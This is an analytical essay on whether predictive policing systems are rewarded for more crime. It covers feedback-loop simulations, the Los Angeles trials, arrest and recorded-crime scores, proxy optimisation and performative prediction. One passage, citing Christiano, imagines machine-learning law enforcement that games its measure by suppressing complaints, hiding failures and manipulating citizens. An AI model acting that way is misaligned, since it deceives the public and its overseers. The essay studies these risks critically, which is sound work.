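In a 2022 experiment, also described in the Baltimore study, Chapman and colleagues isolated the feedback loop. They scattered artificial crimes uniformly at random, so that there were no real hotspots, and simulated PredPol with police in the ten highest-ranked regions. Clear hotspots had formed after 48 days, but none formed when they removed the feedback. The Baltimore researchers object that a rule that sends police to exactly ten regions will concentrate them there even if every region has the same rank. That seems right, and it suggests that a shortage of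 officers is part of the mechanism, since a department that could patrol everywhere would have no unpatrolled areas to misjudge.

*FairSense* examines which conditions make the loop strong. Its simulated system flags the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime each day. Police then discover 80% to 100% of the incidents in flagged cells, but only 20% to 50% of the incidents elsewhere. The researchers tried 105 combinations of these rates and the distance over which a patrol has an effect, and measured how unevenly the flagged cells were spread across districts. On average, this measure of unfairness rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulation.

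The discovery rate outside the flagged cells explained 69% of the variation in this measure, while the rate inside them explained only about 5%. Learning about crime in places without patrols may therefore help more than changing what officers do in the places with them. However, the simulation starts from a large gap between the two rates. If owners report nearly every stolen car, the gap for car theft would be much smaller than any the researchers tried, and we could infer little about car theft from their average.

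The Baltimore simulation uses real crime data, and its results are messier. Each day for 300 days, it distributes 40 or 400 officers over the city's neighbourhoods. Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together have a 75% chance. In half of the settings, the public also reports 40% of all crimes. The researchers compared PredPol's model with two versions of an older hotspot method, one using the past month of data and the other about a year. They ran all three on aggravated assaults alone and on all crimes together.

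With PredPol's model, police became less evenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the hotspot method that used one month of data, but in only three with the version that used a longer history. Using more past data seems to slow the feedback loop, just as an urn with more balls in it changes more slowly. PredPol's model was still the most accurate in seven settings, and in most of them it distributed police more evenly than the alternatives on average over the 300 days. Its distribution was more even at the start, but it became uneven faster than theirs did.

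The direction of the bias also depended on the data. When the model used assault records, police attention tended to drift towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, attention drifted towards White ones in most settings. The drift sometimes paused or reversed when reported crime shifted to a new part of the city, which can't happen in an urn model with fixed crime rates. However, the Baltimore researchers treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and applied the same reporting rate everywhere, so their results don't account for the problem that Akpinar and colleagues studied.

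The researchers measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected. Over the 300 days, this share fell in five of PredPol's eight settings, even as the police became more concentrated. The loop would therefore have been a poor strategy for improving accuracy by this measure.

### The arrests in Los Angeles

PredPol's founders object that their forecasts use public reports, not arrests. HRDAG replies that the Oakland data were also crime reports, and included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest. Lum adds that, for the objection to hold, police would have to know equally well about crimes everywhere yet make arrests only in poor and minority neighbourhoods. This reply is good for drug crime, where a "report" often exists because an officer was present, but weaker for burglary and car theft.

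The founders also have field data from the Los Angeles trials. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when officers had the algorithm's map with those on days when they had the analyst's. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. On the algorithm's days, total arrests were unchanged in two of the three police divisions and slightly lower in the third.

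Inside the boxes the picture was different, with about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's having picked places with more crime, and they divide the arrests by the number of reported crimes to check:

| Division | Arrests per reported crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's boxes |
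|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill is statistically significant, and there the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime. This is evidence against the worry that officers who know they are in a computer-selected box will arrest people more readily than in a box a colleague selected. It also counts against the idea that introducing the software caused a general surge in arrests. The Oakland and urn studies can't test either idea, since neither involved real officers.

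The comparison can't rule out a feedback loop, though, because days with either map added to the same police records. If patrols on Monday distorted those records, the distortion was still there on Tuesday, whichever map officers used. A loop that built up over weeks would affect both groups of days and largely cancel out in the comparison. To detect it, researchers would have to randomise whole areas for months and give each area its own records and forecasts.

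The analyst's map is also not a neutral baseline, because an analyst who works from the same history may send officers to the same neighbourhoods. Dividing by reported crime helps only if reporting is equally complete in both sets of boxes. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they have no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They limit their conclusion to forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and partly agree with their critics, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system used arrests or discretionary offences instead.

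Premise 1 is well supported for offences that police mainly discover, but holds only weakly for offences that victims mainly report. The distortion doesn't require anyone to want it in either case. In the urn example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if the officer divides 100 visits equally, the police record 5 crimes in A and 5.5 in B. Once all the visits go to B, they record none in A and 11 in B. Recorded crime in B has doubled and A looks safe, although the amount of crime in each area has not changed.

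Nobody gave this urn a score to maximise, and its crime rates are fixed, so no choice of patrols could have produced more crime. Ensign and colleagues' goal for the system was to distribute patrols in proportion to crime, and by that standard sending every patrol to B is close to the worst possible result. Someone who saw only the outcome might still conclude that the system had learned to maximise the number of crimes it finds, since 11 is the most that one officer can find in 100 visits. The comparison has some basis, because researchers also use urns of this kind to model how simple learners play games, with each added ball acting as a reward.

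## Scores based on arrests and on falling crime

A real system, unlike the urn, may well have a score, such as the number of offenders that officers catch by following its map. Premise 2 is that some change that raises crime would improve the score. This is often true if the score is based on arrests, since officers can only catch people who offend. It is rarely true if the score is based on a fall in recorded crime, because more crime then helps only if it raises the crime figures used for comparison.

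### Prevented crimes produce no arrests

Suppose ten people are ready to steal from a row of shops. Officers in an unmarked car deter none of them and catch two. Officers in a marked car deter seven and catch one of the remaining three. A department that counted arrests would give the marked car half the score of the unmarked one, even though the marked car prevented seven thefts.

The number of arrests is the number of crimes multiplied by the chance that a crime leads to an arrest. When police get better at catching people, that chance goes up, but the number of crimes goes down as would-be offenders notice. As an invented example, take 100 potential burglars, and suppose that the percentage who give up equals the percentage chance of arrest:

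| Chance of arrest | Burglaries | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 |

Arrests peak when the chance of arrest is 50%. Above that point, a 1% increase in the chance of arrest prevents more than 1% of burglaries, so a system that maximised arrests would keep burglaries at 50, and its score would fall if it prevented any more.

Most police departments are probably far below such a peak. In the Los Angeles trials, officers made roughly 6 to 15 arrests for every 100 reported crimes in the boxes. At rates like these, catching more burglars would probably both raise arrests and reduce burglary. An arrest score causes problems before that peak when police choose between deterring crime and catching offenders, as with the two cars, or choose whom to watch.

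### The economics of searches

Economists have studied how police choose whom to watch mainly because of disputes about racial profiling on American highways. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) model police who maximize successful searches minus the cost of searching, and motorists who are less likely to carry drugs if they expect a search. If one group has a higher hit rate (the share of searches that find drugs), officers search it more and its members start to carry less. This continues until the hit rates are equal and officers gain nothing by switching. If officers keep searching a group with a lower hit rate, the economists infer that the officers get something other than hits from those searches, and interpret this as prejudice.

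The police in this model care about hits, not the amount of crime. Persico (2002) found that requiring police to search all groups at the same rate could make crime rise or fall, and that crime would fall if the group police had been searching less responded more to searches. Dominitz and Knowles (2006) instead assumed that police aim to minimise crime. Unprejudiced police may then have different hit rates for different groups, so comparing hit rates no longer reveals prejudice without further assumptions about how the groups respond.

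The two aims lead to different stopping rules. Let p_A(s_A) be the share of group A that offends when police search a share s_A of its members, and likewise for group B. As long as both groups still get some searches, police who want hits stop moving searches between the groups when

p_A(s_A) = p_B(s_B)

and police who want less crime stop when

p_A′(s_A) = p_B′(s_B)

where p′ is the change in offending for a small increase in the search rate. Police who want hits go where the most people offend, while police who want less crime go where the most people would stop offending. Nothing guarantees that these are the same people.

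### A higher score with more crime

The law professor Bernard Harcourt uses this difference to argue against profiling in *Against Prediction* (2007). With a fixed number of searches, police who search one group more must search everyone else less. Offending then falls in the profiled group and rises outside it, and total crime goes up if the rise is larger than the fall.

In an invented example, group A has 200 people, group B has 800, and police make 100 searches. At first they search 20 people in A and 80 in B, which is 10% of each group. At these search rates, 10% of A and 6% of B offend. Harcourt calls such figures natural offending rates, meaning the rates when police search at random without favouring either group. Group A therefore has 20 offenders and group B has 48, or 68 in total. If the police pick people at random within each group, they can expect 20 × 10% + 80 × 6% = 6.8 hits.

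Because A has the higher hit rate, the police move to 60 searches in A and 40 in B. Offending falls to 9% in A and rises to 6.5% in B, where the chance of a search has halved. There are now 18 offenders in A and 52 in B, or 70 in total. The police can expect 60 × 9% + 40 × 6.5% = 8.0 hits. The score has risen by 18% and the number of offenders by 3%.

If offending changes in a straight line between and beyond these two points, other ways of dividing the searches give the following results:

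| Searches in A / B | Offending in A | Offending in B | Offenders | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 10.5% | 5.75% | 67 | 5.75 |
| 20 / 80 | 10% | 6% | 68 | 6.8 |
| 60 / 40 | 9% | 6.5% | 70 | 8.0 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.5% | 6.75% | 71 | 8.15 |
| 100 / 0 | 8% | 7% | 72 | 8.0 |

The plan with the least crime has the lowest score. Premise 2 holds here, and so does premise 3, because the system can cause the extra crime by how it divides the searches.

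However, most of the gain in the score comes from searching a group that already offends more, and the rise in crime is largely a side effect. If offending had stayed at 10% in A and 6% in B, moving to 60 searches in A and 40 in B would have produced 8.4 hits. Deterrence in A removes 0.6 of those hits, and the four additional offenders in B add only 0.2, since police search just one in twenty people there.

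Another part of the table shows an incentive to preserve crime. Officers who look only at current hit rates would put all 100 searches into A, because its rate would still be higher than B's. A planner who anticipated how people respond would stop at 80, because the last 20 searches in A would deter people whom the other 80 might have caught. The planner would deliberately leave more crime in A and score better as a result. Total crime would still be slightly lower than under the officers' plan, because the 20 searches returned to B would deter more crime there than in A. The score is therefore higher when there is more crime where police search, and maximising it can raise or lower total crime.

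Harcourt also warns of a "ratchet effect" on the profiled group. After the move to 60 and 40 searches, A has about a quarter of the offenders but supplies about two thirds of the hits. Using those hits as the department's crime data could start a feedback loop.

### How much depends on responsiveness

The rise in crime depends on how much offending in A falls. Suppose the police move to 60 and 40 searches as before and offending in B rises to 6.5%, but offending in A falls further this time. Before the move there were 68 offenders and 6.8 expected hits.

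| Offending in A after the move | Offenders | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 70 | 8.0 |
| 8% | 68 | 7.4 |
| 7% | 66 | 6.8 |
| 6% | 64 | 6.2 |

If offending in A falls to 7%, the move prevents two offences but leaves the score unchanged. If it falls to 6%, the move prevents four offences but lowers the score, so a system that maximised hits would reject it. A hit score can therefore encourage profiling that raises crime and discourage profiling that works especially well.

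In the original example, each additional percentage point of searching reduces offending by 0.05 points in A and 0.1 points in B. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who makes a similar argument to Harcourt's, stresses the groups' relative size as well as their responsiveness, because a majority contains more people who might start to offend. In this example, though, size makes no difference. Forty searches are 20% of A but only 5% of B, so they change B's search rate by a quarter as much, but B has four times as many people, and the two effects cancel out. Size would matter if the effect of each additional point varied with the search rate, because the same 40 searches change A's rate by more points than B's.

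Harcourt states his condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in offending for a 1% change in policing. He writes that profiling a group with lower elasticity will "probably" increase crime. The qualification is necessary because the groups' offending rates also matter. A's rate starts at 10% and B's at 6%, so the same percentage fall removes more offenders per person in A. If both groups are searched at the same rate to begin with, shifting a few searches towards A raises crime only if A's elasticity is less than six tenths of B's.

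Nobody seems to have good measurements of these responses. Harcourt acknowledges that American data on highway searches contain neither elasticities nor natural offending rates, and that police would have to search at random to measure those rates. In *Rethinking Racial Profiling*, he describes economists, lawyers and judges who study the search data and often reach opposite conclusions. By 2009, in *Henry Louis Gates and Racial Profiling*, he was calling profiling counter-productive to reducing crime, but his argument can't establish that without those measurements. Peter Moskos, in a review of *Against Prediction*, finds the idea intriguing "but more as theory than as practice" and points out that the idea requires policing to deter white people more than Black people.

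A supporter of prediction could also reply that the police are predicting the wrong thing. If they predicted how people would respond to searches, they could search wherever searching would prevent the most crime. This seems right in principle, but a system can score well on hits without such predictions. The police also could not make these predictions from hit data alone, unless the department varied its search rates and chose people at random within each group. Officers normally search people they already suspect, so hit rates are usually much higher than offending rates.

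The groups in this argument can be any parts of the population that respond differently to police, not only ethnic groups. In *Ich weiß, was du nächsten Sommer getan haben wirst*, a study of predictive policing in Austria, Adensamer and Klausner (2019) object that forecasting systems ignore these differences, which could reverse the expected effect. The same could apply to boxes on a map. If dealers on one corner keep selling whatever the police do, while burglars elsewhere watch for patrol cars, a map that maximised arrests would keep patrols on the corner and away from the burglars.

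### Falling recorded crime

A department that scores its system on the fall in recorded crime avoids this problem, because a deterred burglary now improves the score. But recorded crime depends on both the number of crimes and the share that gets recorded, so the score also improves if fewer victims report.

Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and police record half of them, or 500. If patrols prevent 100 crimes, police record 450, a 10% fall. Recorded crime falls by the same amount if patrols prevent nothing but one in ten of the victims who would have reported a crime decides not to.

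In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals they stand in for. One of his examples is "Reducing reported crimes, vs. actually preventing crime." He argues that trial and error works well for easily measured goals, and that machine learning will widen the gap between the two kinds by searching through far more strategies than people could. He imagines law enforcement that at first drives down complaints and makes people report feeling safer, but later gets these results by suppressing complaints, hiding its own failures and manipulating citizens.

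Christiano sketches this as a possible future and gives no evidence that any police system works this way. His example also doesn't require crime to rise, only that it stop affecting the score. Crime could still rise while the score improves if heavy-handed patrols both provoke crime and make victims less willing to call the police. In the city above, crime might rise to 1,100 while the recorded share dropped to 40%, leaving 440 recorded crimes, a 12% fall. But the additional 100 crimes would have hurt the score, since only 400 would have been recorded without them. The system would have an incentive to discourage reports, and the rise in crime would be a side effect.

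Police can also lower crime figures after a victim reports a crime, for instance by reclassifying rape reports as "unfounded". Laurel Eckhouse uses such reclassification as a measure of manipulation of crime statistics.

A score based on falling crime rewards not looking for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug sales. Each arrest for a drug sale adds one to both the arrest count and recorded crime. A system scored on arrests would therefore send officers to a corner where drugs are sold, and a system scored on falling crime would keep them away, although the number of drug sales might be the same in both cases.

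### An inflated baseline

A score based on falling crime usually measures the fall from the crime recorded in an earlier period, called the baseline. More crime during that period can therefore improve the score directly. If one city's recorded crime goes from 1,000 to 900, it has fallen by 10%. If another city's goes from 1,100 to 900, it has fallen by 18%. The second city gets the better score, although it recorded 100 more crimes over the two periods.

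An additional crime in the first period raises the score almost as much as preventing one in the second. If crimes fall from 1,000 in the first period to 900 in the second, each additional crime in the first raises the percentage fall by about 0.09 points, and each crime prevented in the second raises it by 0.1 points.

To exploit this, a system must be able to influence the baseline and must be rewarded for the change between the baseline and the later period. A forecasting tool that a department installs after the baseline year cannot affect that year's figure. A tool already in use could influence the baseline if the department compared each year with the one before, but a rise in crime would normally lower the tool's score for that year. Suppose the department adds up the yearly percentage changes, counting falls as positive and rises as negative, and crime goes from 1,000 to 1,100 and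 then to 900. The score is −10 + 18.2, or 8.2. If crime had stayed at 1,000 in the middle year, the score would have been 0 + 10, or 10. Inflating the baseline improves the total score only if nobody scores the year in which crime rises, or if the department rewards falls without penalising rises.

Police and vendors have easier ways to get a high baseline than causing crime. Officers could record minor incidents more thoroughly before a trial than during it. A vendor could offer its software to a district that has just had an unusually bad year, where crime would probably have fallen anyway. Either would produce a large fall in a before-and-after comparison without anyone causing more crime, so such a fall is weak evidence that the software worked and no evidence that anyone raised crime first.

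An evaluation can avoid relying on an earlier baseline by comparing places or days over the same period, as the Los Angeles trials did with their two kinds of map. But this comparison can mislead in a similar way if crime moves between the places or days being compared. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 burglaries, and 100 then shift from the district with the software to the one without it. The first district now has 900 and the second has 1,100. The software appears to have made a difference of 200 burglaries, although it has prevented none.

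### When maximising a proxy does harm

Arrests and recorded crime are both proxies, and nearly every proxy leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when this does harm. In their model, people value several features of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point getting more of one feature means accepting less of another. The proxy depends on only some of these features. They prove that if an optimiser settles at the highest possible value of the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it further, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy.

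The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), illustrates this with two features, x and y. For policing, x could stand for safety from crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft, and y for safety from crimes they often don't, such as domestic abuse. The true value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The total, x + y, is highest at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A police force that cares only about x will end up at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If it started at 3 and 3, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. The total may have risen at first, because the force had unused resources and could raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y. If it started at 2 and 2, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so the proxy has done some good even though it leaves out y.

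Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible to reach or worse than any chosen standard. The second is that some neglected feature can fall low enough. Neth objects that the second condition may fail, as in the case that starts at 2 and 2, where y reaches zero before much harm is done. He also objects that compactness excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, even though proxies can do harm under those measures too.

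Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every achievable world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition seems plausible for policing, since few people would prefer a city with hardly any recorded burglary if police there ignored domestic abuse entirely. Another neglected feature is the burden on innocent people. In Anderson v. Cornejo, which *Is Racial Profiling a Nondiscriminatory Policing Strategy?* discusses, ninety Black women complained of discriminatory searches by customs officials at Chicago's O'Hare Airport. None of the searches found contraband, and a count of hits would not have included what the women went through.

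The theorem fits neglected crimes better than it fits reporting or arrests. The recorded-crime score leaves out victims' willingness to report, but that willingness also affects the score, because every additional report makes it worse. A system could therefore gain by reducing willingness to report even if that freed no resources. A score based on arrests depends partly on crime itself. The theorem also cannot establish premise 2 by itself, because harm to people's interests in the model covers more than a rise in crime.

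Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusions concern the long run, and their paper does not show how quickly things go wrong. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, the conference that accepted the paper, questioned how far its results apply to real settings. A police department has limited officers, and many other factors influence crime, so it may never push a score close to its maximum. Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard.

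Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the neglected features constant or changing the proxy regularly, so that it covers the features where resources currently do the most good. Both remedies are hard to apply because the department would need to know about the features missing from its score, which it often left out because it couldn't measure them. Neth more modestly suggests that optimising should stop when things start to get worse. A department could try this by surveying residents about crimes they had suffered, reported or not, and suspending the score if recorded crime fell while the survey figures rose. It would still have to work out why those figures rose, since crime can increase for reasons unrelated to where the police went.

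## Scores based on forecast accuracy

Developers mostly train and compare forecasting models by their accuracy, not by arrests or falling crime. Accuracy would seem the safest of these scores if forecasts had no effect on events, because the only way to score well would be to forecast correctly. But police forecasts do affect events. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a crime forecast that sends police to a place where they may deter crime. For accuracy scores, premise 2 therefore depends on whether forecasts would be more accurate if there were more crime.

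### Stable and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, a program fits a model to data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the source depend on the model in use. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

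Here ℓ is the loss and Z is a data point, such as the features of a box and whether a crime occurred there.

A model can be the best in two ways. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Its chance of heads depends on a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and also on the forecast. The forecast chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared error, the two solutions are:

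stable: θ = μ/(1 − ε)

optimal: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and X is +1, the stable model forecasts a 72.2% chance of heads, which matches the true chance. The optimal model forecasts 75%, which raises the true chance to 72.5%. Although this forecast is 2.5 points too high, its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 instead of 0.2006) because moving the true chance further from 50% makes the coin easier to predict.

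Deterrence works in the opposite direction, so ε should be negative for policing. In this example, heads represents a crime in a box, X is +1 for busy boxes and −1 for quiet ones, and ε is −0.1. The stable model correctly forecasts a 68.2% chance of crime in busy boxes. The optimal model forecasts 66.7%, which attracts slightly less patrol, and the true chance rises to 68.3%. In quiet boxes the optimal model overstates the risk, and the true chance falls from 31.8% to 31.7%. The score rewards a little more crime in busy boxes, but the effect is tiny and the fall in quiet boxes cancels it out.

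Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, and the paper calls reducing it learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and the paper calls reducing it steering. The equation is true by definition, but it separates two ways to lower the loss, which are becoming a better forecaster and making the world easier to forecast.

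Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, use "steering" a bit differently, to mean helping people achieve good outcomes. They discuss American school districts that predict which students may not graduate, so that schools can help them. Squared error measures only the accuracy of these forecasts, whereas a loss of 1 − y, where y is 1 if the student graduates, rewards only graduation, whatever the forecast was. A police department presumably wants steering in Kim and Perdomo's sense, towards less crime, but a score based on accuracy can only reward steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, towards whatever is easier to predict.

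### Squared error rewards predictable crime

Suppose a box has a probability p of a crime tonight, and the forecast is exactly p. If a crime occurs, the squared error is (1 − p)², and if none occurs it is p². The expected error is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Chance of a crime | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 98% | 0.0196 |

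No forecaster can get below these figures without changing the chance of a crime. The error is smallest when crime almost never happens or almost always does. A system that forecasts a 10% chance of crime in a box would therefore score better if the chance fell to 2% or rose to 98%, but a rise to less than 90% would make its score worse.

Small boxes on a single night are nearly always at the low end of this table, where the nearer way to a better score is less crime. Premise 2 therefore fails for any change that a patrol map could plausibly cause. The same is true of the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, warn that forecasters may have an incentive to bring about outcomes with lower entropy (less uncertainty), but making a rare crime rarer also lowers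 entropy.

More crime can instead make forecasts more accurate if they cover a longer period. Suppose a box has an average of 0.02 crimes a day, occurring at random times, and the model forecasts the chance of at least one crime in the next 90 days. That chance is 83%, with an expected error of 0.138. If the rate rises to 0.03 a day, the chance becomes 93% and the error falls to 0.063. The same rise would make nightly forecasts less accurate. It would also worsen a score that compared the forecast and actual number of crimes over the 90 days, because the number varies more when the average is higher. Premise 2 can therefore depend on a choice that looks purely technical, such as whether the model forecasts "any crime this quarter" or "how many".

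*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and very slightly more is right on average, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible. Always forecasting 0%, or always forecasting 100%, gives an error of 0.01. If the event were a burglary, the forecaster could score equally well whether burglars visited a street almost never or almost every night. This requires forecasts that largely fulfil themselves, whereas a deterrent patrol makes the forecast burglary less likely. Such forecasts are more plausible for recorded drug offences, because officers are more likely to search where they expect to find drugs.

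Switching to another standard accuracy score doesn't solve the problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies two ways a forecast could affect the outcome. If the chance of an event moves towards the forecast, forecasters gain by understating chances below 50% and overstating those above. If extreme forecasts instead pull the chance back towards 50%, they gain by doing the opposite. Chan proves that in both cases no strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast best, unless the chance is already 0%, 50% or 100%. In the first case, the dishonest forecast for a rare crime is too low, which reduces the crime rate.

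### Crime inside the flagged boxes

The US National Institute of Justice has offered prize money for high scores on the predictive accuracy index (PAI). It ran a crime forecasting contest using nearly a million calls to the police in Portland, Oregon. According to *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (2018), which describes a winning entry, the contest had 40 prizes for the highest scores on the PAI and a related index.

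Suppose the flagged boxes cover 5% of a city and would contain 20 of its 100 crimes if nobody acted on the forecast. The PAI is then the 20% share of crime divided by the 5% share of land, or 4.0. Here is how it changes with the crimes:

| Change | Crimes in boxes | All crimes | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Patrols prevent 10 crimes in the boxes | 10 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 20 more crimes occur in the boxes | 40 | 120 | 6.7 |
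| 40 fewer crimes occur elsewhere | 20 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Crime doubles everywhere | 40 | 200 | 4.0 |

*DRHotNet* (2019), which describes software for finding hotspots, explains that a high PAI indicates that crimes are concentrated in a small area. The score does not measure the number of crimes. If the score is 4.0, one more crime in the boxes raises it by about 0.16, while one fewer crime elsewhere raises it by only 0.04. Premise 2 clearly holds for this score, and it holds for rare crimes too.

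Premise 3 is harder to satisfy, because patrols in a box usually prevent crime there. The more realistic danger is a map that sends officers where they prevent little crime. For example, two maps might flag the same amount of land. Without patrols, 20 of the city's 100 crimes would happen in the first map's boxes and 15 in the second's. Patrols would prevent 10 crimes in the first map's boxes but only one in the second's.

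| Map | PAI without patrols | PAI with patrols | Crimes in the city with patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 2.2 | 90 |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.8 | 99 |

A vendor who compared the maps in use and kept the one with the higher PAI would choose the second, and the city would have nine more crimes than with the first. The second map has the higher PAI because patrols on it were less effective. Crime would still be lower than without any patrols.

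The PAI can also rise when patrols discover offences. Patrols in the original boxes could prevent 10 of the 20 crimes there and find 30 offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The boxes would then have 40 of 120 recorded crimes, for a score of 6.7, even though crime had fallen. For offences that police mostly discover themselves, this is probably a much easier way to raise the score than letting crime continue.

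The contest's other measure, the predictive efficiency index (PEI), has a similar problem. *Burglary in London* (2019) defines it as the number of crimes in the flagged boxes divided by the highest number in any set of boxes with the same total area. Suppose the flagged boxes would have 20 crimes without patrols, the most of any such set, and a separate set with the same area has 15. If patrols sent to the flagged boxes prevent 10 of the 20 crimes, the index falls from 100% to at most 10/15, or 67%, even though the forecast was perfect.

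### Successful patrols and retraining

A forecast is self-defeating if it becomes inaccurate because people act on it. Kim and Perdomo point out that if schools correctly identify students at risk and then help them, the predictions will look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a similar example from hospitals, where a high predicted risk of readmission leads staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient from coming back. A burglary forecast is also self-defeating if it brings a patrol car that prevents the burglary.

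Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose a box has a 60% chance of a burglary without a patrol and a 20% chance with one, and police patrol it only if the forecast is above 50%. A forecast above 50% brings a patrol, which lowers the true chance to 20%, while a forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 60%. A program that kept updating its forecast to match the latest burglary rate would switch between 60% and 20% indefinitely.

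If police respond more gradually, the forecasts can settle down with retraining. Suppose an area averages 10 − 0.5f burglaries a month, where f is the forecast number, because a higher forecast brings more patrols. A forecast of 10 leads to 5 burglaries. The program then forecasts 5, which brings fewer patrols and leads to 7.5 burglaries. A forecast of 7.5 leads to 6.25, and the numbers converge on the stable point of 6.67, where the forecast matches its result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved. If each forecast burglary instead brought enough patrols to prevent 1.5 burglaries, the swings in the forecasts would grow.

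Retraining doesn't select forecasts for their effect on crime, because each round only fits the model to data already collected. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's equation, it reduces the first term and leaves out the bracket. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022), which names predictive policing as a setting where models affect their own data, also notes that retraining does not directly minimise performative risk. There can also be several stable points, some with more crime than others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that which one is reached depends on things like the starting forecast, not on which would score best.

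In the burglary example, if burglaries occur independently at random, the variance of the monthly count equals its average. A model that steers to minimize expected squared error would then forecast 6.78 burglaries. This is slightly too high, but it brings a few more patrols, which reduce the average from 6.67 to 6.61. The optimal model exaggerates crime because doing so reduces burglaries, and fewer burglaries are easier to predict, as in the nightly forecasts of a single box.

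Finding this forecast would require knowing how burglaries would respond to forecasts that nobody has made yet. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Those data generally don't show how another model would perform once people acted on it, however. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that finding the optimal model usually requires exploring the entire relationship between models and the data they produce. PredPol's nightly fit doesn't explore this relationship, but a process that tried several models on the streets and compared their scores would explore part of it, even if nobody intended to steer anything.

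### Testing on past data or without patrols

Developers can object that these calculations assume a bad test. If they test a forecast on crimes that it could not have influenced, there is no reward for influencing crime. Such tests are already common. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) fitted a model to crimes in Bogotá up to the end of August 2017 and checked its hotspots against recorded crimes from the next four weeks. In the silent tests in Maidstone and Los Angeles, officers did not see the forecasts, so the forecasts could not influence crime.

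This objection seems right but limited. In the example with two maps, the first would score higher in a test without patrols, because the test compares only how well the maps identify crime that would otherwise happen. Testing every candidate on the same earlier records also leaves out Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's second term, so steering doesn't raise a candidate's score. Premise 2 then fails for the PAI as well, at least while the test data come from before the system was in use.

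Once a system has been in use for a few years, the city's crime data include the effects of the patrols it directed. A new version tested on those data may look accurate because it flags the places where the old version sent officers, who then recorded crime there. Records from before the software avoid this problem, but they become less relevant as the city changes, and they still reflect where officers patrolled at the time.

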